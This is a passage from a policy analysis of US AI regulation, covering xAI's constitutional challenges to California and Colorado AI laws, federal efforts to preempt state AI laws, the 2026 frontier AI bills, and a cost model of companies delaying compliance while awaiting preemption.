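| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's AB 2655 | Large platforms must remove or label deceptive AI-generated election content | Free speech, conflict with federal law | A judge struck down much of it in 2025 |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers must publish a summary of their training data | Trade secrets, vagueness, compelled speech | A judge refused to block it in March 2026, and xAI appealed |
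| Colorado's SB 24-205 | Developers must guard against discriminatory decisions by AI | Compelled speech, vagueness, interstate commerce, equal protection | The legislature repealed it before it took effect |

X argued that AB 2655 violated the First Amendment, but it won mainly because of Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for other people's posts. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) says the court found significant portions of AB 2655 preempted. It isn't clear whether X removed or labeled any election deepfakes to comply before the ruling.

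That victory wouldn't help xAI much with Grok, which makes its own images just as ChatGPT composes its own answers.

### Training data and trade secrets

AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), the law requires developers of any generative AI system released since January 2022 to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to build it, covering 12 categories of information. xAI sued three days before the law took effect.

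xAI's main argument was that forcing it to publish a trade secret amounts to taking its private property, which the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to do without paying. The company said its choice of training data was such a secret, valuable because competitors don't know it. It told the court that California's law would "eviscerate" trade-secret protection, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026).

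The strength of xAI's argument depends on how much detail California demands. A competitor could learn something useful from a list of every dataset xAI had bought, but much less from a sentence saying that the company used public websites, licensed books and posts from X.

xAI also called the law too vague. The Constitution requires a law to give people fair notice of what they must do, and xAI said it couldn't tell how detailed a "high-level summary" had to be. This sits awkwardly with its claim that the law would destroy its secrets, because it had to know roughly what the law demanded to say that. But a company that can't tell where the line is may disclose too much to be safe, so both complaints could be justified.

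Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on March 4. He wrote that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). A judge can't easily decide whether a summary would expose a secret if the company won't explain what the secret is, and xAI could have shown him the details confidentially.

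Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but that wasn't enough for an injunction before trial, as MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reported. xAI then appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to the IAPP (2026), a privacy professionals' association.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado was the first state to pass a broad law on AI and discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205 in May 2024. It covered AI systems that played a substantial part in important decisions about a person, such as whether to offer them a job, a loan or medical care. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", publish how they managed that risk, and tell the attorney general within 90 days of learning that their system had probably discriminated. Businesses that used the systems had to write risk-management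 policies and assess the systems' effects.

Polis expressed reservations when he signed the act, and a few weeks later he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor said they wanted to revise it. In 2025 Weiser called it "really problematic". Legislators met in a special session that August but only postponed the act's start date to June 30, 2026.

On March 17, 2026, a working group appointed by the governor published a draft of a narrower replacement. xAI sued Weiser on April 9. On April 24 the Justice Department asked to join the suit on xAI's side, and the court agreed the same day. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that the department had never before intervened in a case against a state's AI rules. In December, President Trump had ordered federal lawyers to challenge such laws.

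Also on April 24, Weiser joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the case, and said he wouldn't enforce the act or any replacement until he had written rules for it, according to StateScoop (2026). Three days later a magistrate judge approved a pause that protects companies from penalties for anything they do up to two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, as Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reported. xAI hadn't yet made that request, and the court hadn't ruled on any of its arguments.

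Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1. The Senate passed it within a week, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026), and Polis signed it on May 14. The new act drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, along with mandatory risk-management programs and annual impact assessments. In *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) rank the programs and assessments among the old act's most burdensome requirements. Companies must still tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them.

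xAI never had to decide whether to comply with the 2024 act, because Colorado repealed it before it took effect.

### Did Colorado tell Grok what to say?

xAI's central argument was that the act would force it to speak. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people express its views, and xAI says that building a model involves editorial choices about what the model should say. It describes Grok as committed to evidence and reason. In its view, a duty to prevent unequal outcomes would have made it train Grok to repeat Colorado's opinions about race.

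The free-speech argument is most convincing when a user asks Grok about politics, and much less so when an employer uses Grok to reject job applicants. A manager who rejects applicants because of their race can't defend that as free speech, and it would be odd if using software gave the manager that defense. Colorado's act applied to important decisions about people, not to Grok's opinions in general. But xAI sells one general-purpose model for both uses, so a change it made for employers might alter Grok's other answers.

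xAI also challenges Colorado's disclosure rules in its complaint. Courts usually allow a state to require purely factual, uncontroversial statements in advertising and similar commercial speech. They have let governments require calorie counts on menus and country-of-origin labels on meat. xAI says this principle doesn't apply to a report on how it prevents bias, because such a report isn't an advertisement and researchers disagree about how to define and measure bias. It suggests that Colorado could test the models itself and publish the results.

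A state that tested the models itself wouldn't have to rely on a company's description of its own product. But it would need experts and money, and its tests might miss problems that only the developer's records reveal. xAI also points out that several developers already publish bias tests voluntarily. That weakens the case for requiring them to publish, but they can stop at any time, and a company with bad results has the most reason not to publish.

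The argument could also threaten SB 53. According to xAI, a disclosure isn't "purely factual" if it involves predictive judgment. A developer must make that kind of judgment to estimate whether its model could help someone build a weapon, and experts disagree about those estimates too. If courts accepted xAI's view, California might have to defend SB 53's transparency report requirement under the strictest constitutional test. Developers that voluntarily publish similar reports may not want to bring that case, but another company could.

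xAI's vagueness claim suffered from its timing. It said the act failed to define terms such as "high-risk" properly and left Weiser to decide what they meant. The act did let him write rules, but he hadn't done so when xAI sued. Rules could have answered some of these objections, although companies would have had little time to read them before June 30.

The Justice Department (2026) argued instead that the act violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The act required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between racial groups, for example, but exempted the use of AI to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The department said the requirement forced companies to discriminate and the exemption allowed them to. The exemption was probably the easiest part of the act to attack, since the Supreme Court has sharply restricted racial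 preferences. Colorado could have removed the exemption and kept the rest of the act.

### Pork, AI and other states' business

xAI also said Colorado was regulating business in other states. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have long inferred from this that states may not discriminate against businesses elsewhere or burden interstate commerce excessively. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

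The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law. The law bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement or born to sows kept that way. Almost all of the pork Californians eat comes from other states, and pork producers argued that California was in effect dictating how farmers in Iowa run their barns. The Court held that a state law isn't automatically invalid because it changes how people do business elsewhere. The justices disagreed about how judges should weigh a law's burdens against its local benefits, so companies can still argue that the burden is too heavy.

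xAI relied on a distinction the Court drew in that decision, between a law that merely affects other states and one that directly regulates transactions there. Colorado's act protected Colorado residents wherever they were. If a Colorado resident visited a clinic in another state and the clinic used Grok for a medical decision, xAI could be liable in Colorado even though it had built Grok in California and has no office in Colorado.

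That example is a fair criticism of how the legislature wrote the act, but it is a weak reason to strike down the whole act. A judge could bar Colorado from applying the act to the out-of-state clinic and still let it protect someone denied a mortgage by a Denver bank. The passage xAI quotes concerns people "with no connection to the State", but xAI says in the same complaint that it has many registered users in Colorado and sells to businesses there. The pork producers lost their challenge even though their product was made almost entirely outside California.

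The decision therefore helps states that regulate AI products sold to their own residents. xAI would have a better case if a state tried to control how developers train models that nobody there uses. California faces less risk from such a challenge because many of the largest developers are based there.

### Was it the lawsuit or the lobbying?

Before xAI sued, the governor's working group had already proposed removing the provisions that the company attacked. The group's draft, published 23 days before the suit, left out the discrimination duty, the developer disclosures and the diversity exemption, according to Cole in *Trump’s DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*. Polis signed the replacement 35 days after the suit, but that timing doesn't by itself show that xAI caused the repeal.

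The differences between the draft and the final law also don't suggest that the lawsuit won concessions. One provision became slightly tougher on companies after xAI and the Justice Department had gone to court. The draft would have given companies 90 days to fix a violation before Weiser could seek penalties. The enacted version gives them 60, and that protection expires after three years, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*.

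The lawsuit could still have affected the timing. Legislators had failed to agree on a substantive revision in 2025, and they introduced the new bill only a week after the Justice Department intervened. However, their session was due to end on May 13, so they had to act quickly to change the law that year. The agreement not to enforce the act had removed some of the pressure, since companies no longer had to be ready by June 30.

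Business opposition and a sympathetic governor explain more of Colorado's decision to replace its AI act than xAI's lawsuit does. The Center Square's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation* (2026) called the replacement business-backed. Governor Polis had asked for changes for two years and had supported a federal proposal to stop states from regulating AI for a decade, according to EPIC, a privacy group that favors state AI laws. The effect of lobbying can't be reliably separated from that of the governor's own convictions, but either would probably have produced something close to the new act without the lawsuit.

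Businesses kept pressing for changes after they got the new law. At a hearing on October 26, they asked Weiser to revise his draft rules. Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that companies should have at least a year to comply after Weiser finished the rules. Weiser had promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but the Chamber wanted a binding commitment.

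The new act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Colorado may not be able to enforce it immediately. According to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, xAI's case was still pending in early October, and the company has 28 days after the final rules to ask for an injunction or amend its complaint. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that the suit could delay the new act too. xAI may have less to complain about now, since the legislature removed most of what the company had challenged.

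### Is suing first a form of defiance?

A company that challenges a law in court accepts the judge's authority to uphold it. xAI sued over a Colorado law before it took effect, whereas Uber responded to rules it disliked by putting unpermitted cars on the road in San Francisco. An early ruling also helps states, because the legislature can fix any unconstitutional part of a law before businesses spend money on compliance and residents come to depend on it.

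Suing first can still delay a law, but the chance of success depends heavily on how much the state's attorney general wants to defend it. In Colorado, companies got a pause without a judge finding that they deserved one, because the attorney general had wanted the law changed for almost two years. California defended AB 2013, so xAI's suit didn't delay that law.

xAI couldn't have used the same method for the Grok images. It had plausible constitutional objections to publishing its training data, but no court would have declared in advance that it had a right to help people make sexual images of children. For conduct like that, a company can only prevent it or deal with the consequences. The delay also does a different kind of damage. Colorado can give job applicants in 2027 most of the information they would have received in 2026, but it is very hard to withdraw a fake nude photograph once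 people have copied it.

Suing over a law doesn't excuse a company from obeying it unless a judge or the state agrees to a pause. California never agreed to one for AB 2013, so xAI has had to publish a summary of its training data since January 1, 2026. It is unclear whether xAI did so while the case continued. Knowingly withholding the summary after Bernal's ruling in March would be defiance, even with an appeal pending.

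## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

xAI had to challenge state AI laws one at a time. Congress could displace dozens of them with a single clause in a federal statute. Republicans in Congress and the White House have been trying to restrain state AI laws since 2025, but by early December 2026 Congress had not overridden any of them. Their efforts could still affect compliance, because a company that expects a rule to disappear has less reason to obey it.

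### How federal law displaces state law

Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides state law. Lawyers call this preemption. In express preemption, Congress writes a clause naming the state laws it wants to displace, and the courts decide what the clause covers.

Which state laws a federal clause would override depends heavily on its wording. Bullock (2026) explains in *Congress Should Do Something* that a clause covering state laws "relating to" AI would displace almost any state law connected with AI. A clause limited to laws that "expressly" regulate AI would miss a law that had the same effect without mentioning AI.

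Courts often judge a law by what it does rather than by its label. California once banned slaughterhouses from selling meat from pigs that couldn't walk. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a federal meat-inspection law displaced the ban, because otherwise a state could impose any rule it liked on slaughterhouses by calling it a rule about sales. California won the later pork case that xAI cited against Colorado, but the producers there didn't rely on a federal preemption clause.

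Federal law can also displace state law without such a clause. Field preemption applies when Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state regulation, as it has with nuclear reactor safety. Conflict preemption applies when a company can't obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. For example, if federal law required developers to keep a security flaw secret for 90 days and a state required them to publish it within 15, the federal rule would override the state's.

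Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, so a company has little federal law on which to base either argument. An executive order can't fill that gap. Until Congress acts, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) puts it, "executive policy preferences alone do not erase state law". The president can tell federal officials how to use the powers Congress has given them, including whom to sue and which rules to propose, but he can't change a developer's duties under California law. A federal agency can sometimes preempt state law with a regulation if Congress has given it authority over the subject.

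### The moratorium

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law that restricted AI models or automated decisions, though they could have kept laws that made AI easier to develop or use. It would have made Colorado's AI Act unenforceable, as well as SB 53, which was still a bill. Bullock notes that the moratorium offered essentially no federal rules in exchange.

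A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but its provisions must concern federal spending or revenue. The Senate Commerce Committee therefore made the moratorium a condition of receiving federal broadband money, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. Seventeen Republican governors objected in a letter of June 27. Negotiators then offered to shorten the moratorium to five years, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. That vote overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after the compromise collapsed.

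Republicans tried again in November, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). They wanted to attach the language to the annual defense bill. Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders in protest, and Republicans dropped the idea in early December.

### The executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on December 11, 2025. He told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" laws. States with laws on the list would lose certain leftover broadband funds, as far as federal law allowed.

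Trump also told agencies to consider withholding other grants unless a state agreed not to enforce its AI law while it received the money. Under such an agreement, the law would remain law, but companies could ignore it. An attorney general who already disliked the law might welcome the offer.

The order also threatened SB 53. The Commerce Department had to identify laws that might unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information, and SB 53 consists largely of disclosure rules. Trump asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. He also wanted a legislative proposal that had to spare state laws on child safety, data-center infrastructure and the government's own use of AI. The order put no such limits on the task force, but the White House said it wouldn't target laws that protected children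 or consumers.

In June 2026, the Associated Press reported that there was no indication the White House had gone to court against a state's AI law or withheld any money. But the Justice Department had joined xAI's case against Colorado in April. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) still described it as an open question whether the task force would produce a court ruling before Congress passed a statute.

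The department had already created a separate task force in early November to coordinate its own criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

### The Federal Trade Commission's theory

Trump had also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices, to explain when that ban preempts state AI laws. The commission responded on July 1, 2026, almost four months late by Tech Policy Press's count, by voting 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement.

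The statement relies on conflict preemption. Suppose a state requires a developer to change its chatbot's accurate answers to avoid discrimination. Users expect accuracy, so the developer would be deceiving them, which federal law forbids. The state law would therefore be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", in the words of the FTC's announcement.

The commission's example was Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). But the theory could cover other laws. According to *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*, by the law firm Spencer Fane, the commission would consider users deceived even if the developer changed the answers to comply with state law.

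The privacy group EPIC argued in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that only Congress can preempt these laws, that Congress had refused to, and that the commission couldn't get around this with a policy statement. EPIC also denied that obeying a state consumer-protection law could be deceptive. It accused the commission of discouraging companies from following state law by threatening to sue those that did.

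EPIC is probably right about the policy statement. Agencies can sometimes preempt state law through regulations, but a policy statement normally sets out how an agency reads the law, and it doesn't bind a judge. The commission's theory also concerns only undisclosed changes to a model's answers, so a developer could obey both federal and state law by telling users that it adjusts some answers to comply with state law.

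The statement was still a proposal in late November. It would hardly affect SB 53, which doesn't require developers to change a model's answers. An FCC reporting standard could affect SB 53 much more, but by early December there was no public sign that the FCC had adopted one. The FCC's authority mainly covers communications networks, so a developer would have trouble arguing that Congress had put the agency in charge of AI safety reports.

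### Three years without state rules on development

Only Congress could override state AI laws the way Trump wanted, and in March 2026 the White House sent it a framework for a national AI law. By June, according to Tech Times, officials were offering to support other technology bills, including one on children's online safety, if Congress would preempt some state laws.

On June 4, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development included training a model and testing it before release. The laws most affected would have been SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois.

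Unlike the moratorium, the draft would have set federal requirements in return for overriding state laws. Large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months. Fines could have reached $1 million per violation for each day it continued, so publishing a framework 30 days late could have cost a developer $30 million. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that developers would have had to report some incidents even if nobody was hurt. The draft might therefore have covered an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which fell below SB 53's threshold.

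Bullock called this the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought the draft would do more harm than good as written. He expected courts to ask what a state law did in practice, as they had with the slaughterhouses. If they did, the draft would also displace California's training-data law (AB 2013) and a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. Many laws on children's use of chatbots would be in doubt too, because companies might have to train their models differently to obey them. Bullock worried even more about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029.

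The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, liked its focus on catastrophic risk but objected to the preemption. He said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

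Obernolte and Trahan tried again on July 23 with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could have kept their child-protection laws and their rules for businesses that use AI. House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

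| Attempt | What it would have displaced | What became of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Nearly all state laws restricting AI | The Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Defense bill language, late 2025 | Enforcement of state AI laws | Republicans dropped it |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Nothing directly, but it authorized lawsuits and funding threats | The Justice Department joined the Colorado case |
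| FTC policy statement, July 2026 | Laws that make developers change accurate answers | Still a proposal in late November |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on model development, for three years | The sponsors replaced it with a narrower bill |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | Trahan rewrote the preemption clause in November |

### What the states did

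Trump's order doesn't seem to have discouraged state legislators. In its June survey, the Associated Press found that Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon had all passed chatbot laws in 2026. Illinois passed its frontier AI law, including the audit requirement, almost unanimously. When the Associated Press asked its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, about Trump's threat, she said, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent."

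State legislators had introduced about 1,400 AI bills by July 2026, compared with just over 1,200 in all of 2025, according to EPIC. These counts are weak evidence that states were willing to defy Trump, because introducing a bill takes little effort and more than 80% of AI bills fail. The chatbot laws are also weak evidence, because Trump had said he would leave child-safety laws alone. Illinois's law is better evidence because it regulates how developers manage catastrophic risk and requires them to publish what they do.

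Some states did narrow their laws. The week Trump signed the order, New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text of the RAISE Act, her state's frontier AI bill, with that of SB 53, according to Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline*. Colorado repealed its AI Act the following May, three weeks after the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit.

There is little evidence that federal pressure caused either decision. Colorado's governor had wanted to change his state's law since 2024. New York was following a trend that began long before the order. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that state bills had already moved away from liability and toward transparency, partly because of the fight over SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. The Associated Press likewise attributes the retreat from broader bills to governors who thought those bills were too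 hard on the industry.

Federal pressure may still have had less visible effects. If a legislator decided not to introduce a bill because the Justice Department might sue, that decision wouldn't appear in any count. Some governors may also have welcomed Trump's order as an excuse to weaken bills they already disliked.

### One national rule or fifty

One argument for a single national rule is the cost of complying with many state laws. In the order, Trump complained that "50 different regulatory regimes" would be especially hard on startups. Another argument is that developers normally offer the same model everywhere, so the strictest state can end up setting the rules for people in other states, who can't vote for its legislators.

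A stronger argument is that states lack the means to regulate AI developers effectively. Bullock points to Illinois's audit requirement, under which developers will choose and pay their own auditors. Auditors may therefore compete to be the most lenient, and the law doesn't explicitly let any agency write rules against this. A federal agency could license auditors, revoke their licenses, and set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. Bullock says xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory framework, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one.

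The federal government also has powers that no state can match. On June 12, 2026, it used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Claude Fable 5, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. California would have needed a judge's order to do the same. Bullock thinks federal officials had to improvise because Congress had passed no law designed for the purpose.

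State law is the only AI-specific law most developers currently have to obey. If Congress removed it before federal rules were ready, there might be no binding rules for years. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) identifies this gap as the main risk in OpenAI's June proposal for a national law. Congress could end state rules in a day, but there are no agreed methods yet for measuring risks such as loss of control, and the agency that would develop them needs staff and time.

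The "fifty regimes" argument is also weak when applied to frontier developers. Only three states have frontier safety laws, and Bullock calls their transparency provisions substantially identical. Most of the duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford legal review of three similar statutes. The argument is more convincing for laws like Colorado's, which covered thousands of ordinary employers and lenders.

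Many supporters of a national law want it to set a minimum. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate for binding federal safety standards that would let states go further. A minimum would give developers less certainty than a single national rule. But Congress passes AI laws so rarely that it might take years to fix a weak national standard, while a state can amend its own law the next year.

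### The industry's route through Washington

AI developers that want state laws overruled have to persuade Congress, much as Uber persuaded state legislatures to overrule cities.

In June, OpenAI proposed a national version of the three state laws, which it calls "reverse federalism". Congress would adopt the rules and then preempt the states. A federal agency would evaluate each frontier model before release, but according to Khan the agency couldn't block a model, and a developer could release it if the agency missed its deadline.

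Anthropic's position is less clear. In June it proposed a testing system under which the government could block or reverse a release. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that it might even make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

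The industry also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political action committee, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. That is about half of what Uber and its allies spent on Proposition 22. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees for state races. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation.

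The November 2026 elections made quick preemption less likely. Smith (2026) reports in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats won both chambers of Congress and that technology stocks lost $2.5 trillion in the following days. Smith also notes that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, so the result doesn't show whether the industry's spending worked. Without that money, the new Congress might have been even keener to regulate. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026), who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, finds Congress too keen already but expects the threat of a presidential veto to keep any law modest.

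### The December bills

On November 19, Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act with what she calls "floor preemption", meaning it would override state laws that protect people less than it does and leave stronger ones in place. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act from three House members, one of them a Republican, followed within about two weeks. None of the three proposals would displace stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what’s politically acceptable".

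All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Schiff's bill is the closest to a permit system, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Trahan's bill is the least prescriptive and sets no binding safety standards.

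Even a federal law that set only a minimum standard, leaving states free to be more protective, could lead to lawsuits. Suppose it required developers to report any escape from a test environment within 15 days, while a state required reports within 72 hours but only if someone was hurt. The state's deadline would be stricter, but its rule would cover fewer incidents. A developer could argue that the state law isn't more protective overall, and someone would have to decide whether to compare whole laws or individual rules.

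Each of these proposals needs Trump's signature to become law unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override his veto, which would require Republican votes. He could therefore demand broader preemption in exchange for signing. The December bills make preemption of stronger state laws much less likely than it looked in June, but still possible.

### Does it pay to wait for Congress?

A company that expects Congress to override a state law has a reason to delay complying, because the money it spends on compliance would be wasted if the law were overridden. That reason is stronger when compliance requires a large upfront investment.

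Suppose a developer must spend $10 million on a monitoring system to obey a state law. It can build the system now, or wait and build it later if Congress doesn't act. If the law survives, the developer has an even chance of paying a penalty for the delay. If Congress preempts it first, the developer pays nothing. With q as the probability of preemption, the average cost of waiting is

(1 − q) × ($10 million + ½ × penalty)

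and waiting is cheaper whenever this is less than $10 million.

| Chance of preemption | Average cost of waiting, $3 million penalty | Average cost of waiting, $30 million penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $10.4 million | $22.5 million |
| 20% | $9.2 million | $20 million |
| 50% | $5.8 million | $12.5 million |
| 70% | $3.5 million | $7.5 million |

If the penalty is $3 million, the most SB 53 would allow for three violations, a developer can expect to save money by delaying compliance once the chance of preemption passes about 13%. That threshold rises to 60% if the penalty is $30 million. Rumors of federal preemption are therefore much more likely to delay compliance in a state with low penalties. An injunction would also make waiting riskier, because the developer might have to build the system anyway and lose sales in the meantime.

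The calculation assumes that preemption would cancel penalties for past violations. Under the June draft, states couldn't have enforced the affected laws for three years, even if they had already sued. By the time the ban ended, it might have been too late to bring a new case over an old violation. Delay similarly helped companies when Illinois cut the damages in its face and fingerprint cases.

Illinois's annual audit requirement for developers starts in 2028. If Congress had passed a three-year ban on state AI laws in January 2027, the ban would have lasted until January 2030, and state law would not have required the first two audits. A longer preparation period also gives companies more time to get a rule overturned before it applies.

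No developer is publicly known to have disobeyed a state law because it expected Congress to override it. OpenAI and Anthropic published safety frameworks for California's SB 53 while the federal government was trying to weaken state laws. xAI may have published only a cursory framework because it believes the law won't last, but SB 53's low penalties and lack of minimum standards explain it just as well. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which suggests it didn't expect the law to be overridden within months.

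Any decision to wait would be hard for outsiders to detect. A company could quietly postpone hiring auditors or building a monitoring system and blame the delay on technical problems. The best evidence would be an email in which a company's lawyers advised it to wait for Congress. State attorneys general may look for one in their lawsuits against OpenAI, although OpenAI would probably argue that its lawyers' advice is confidential.
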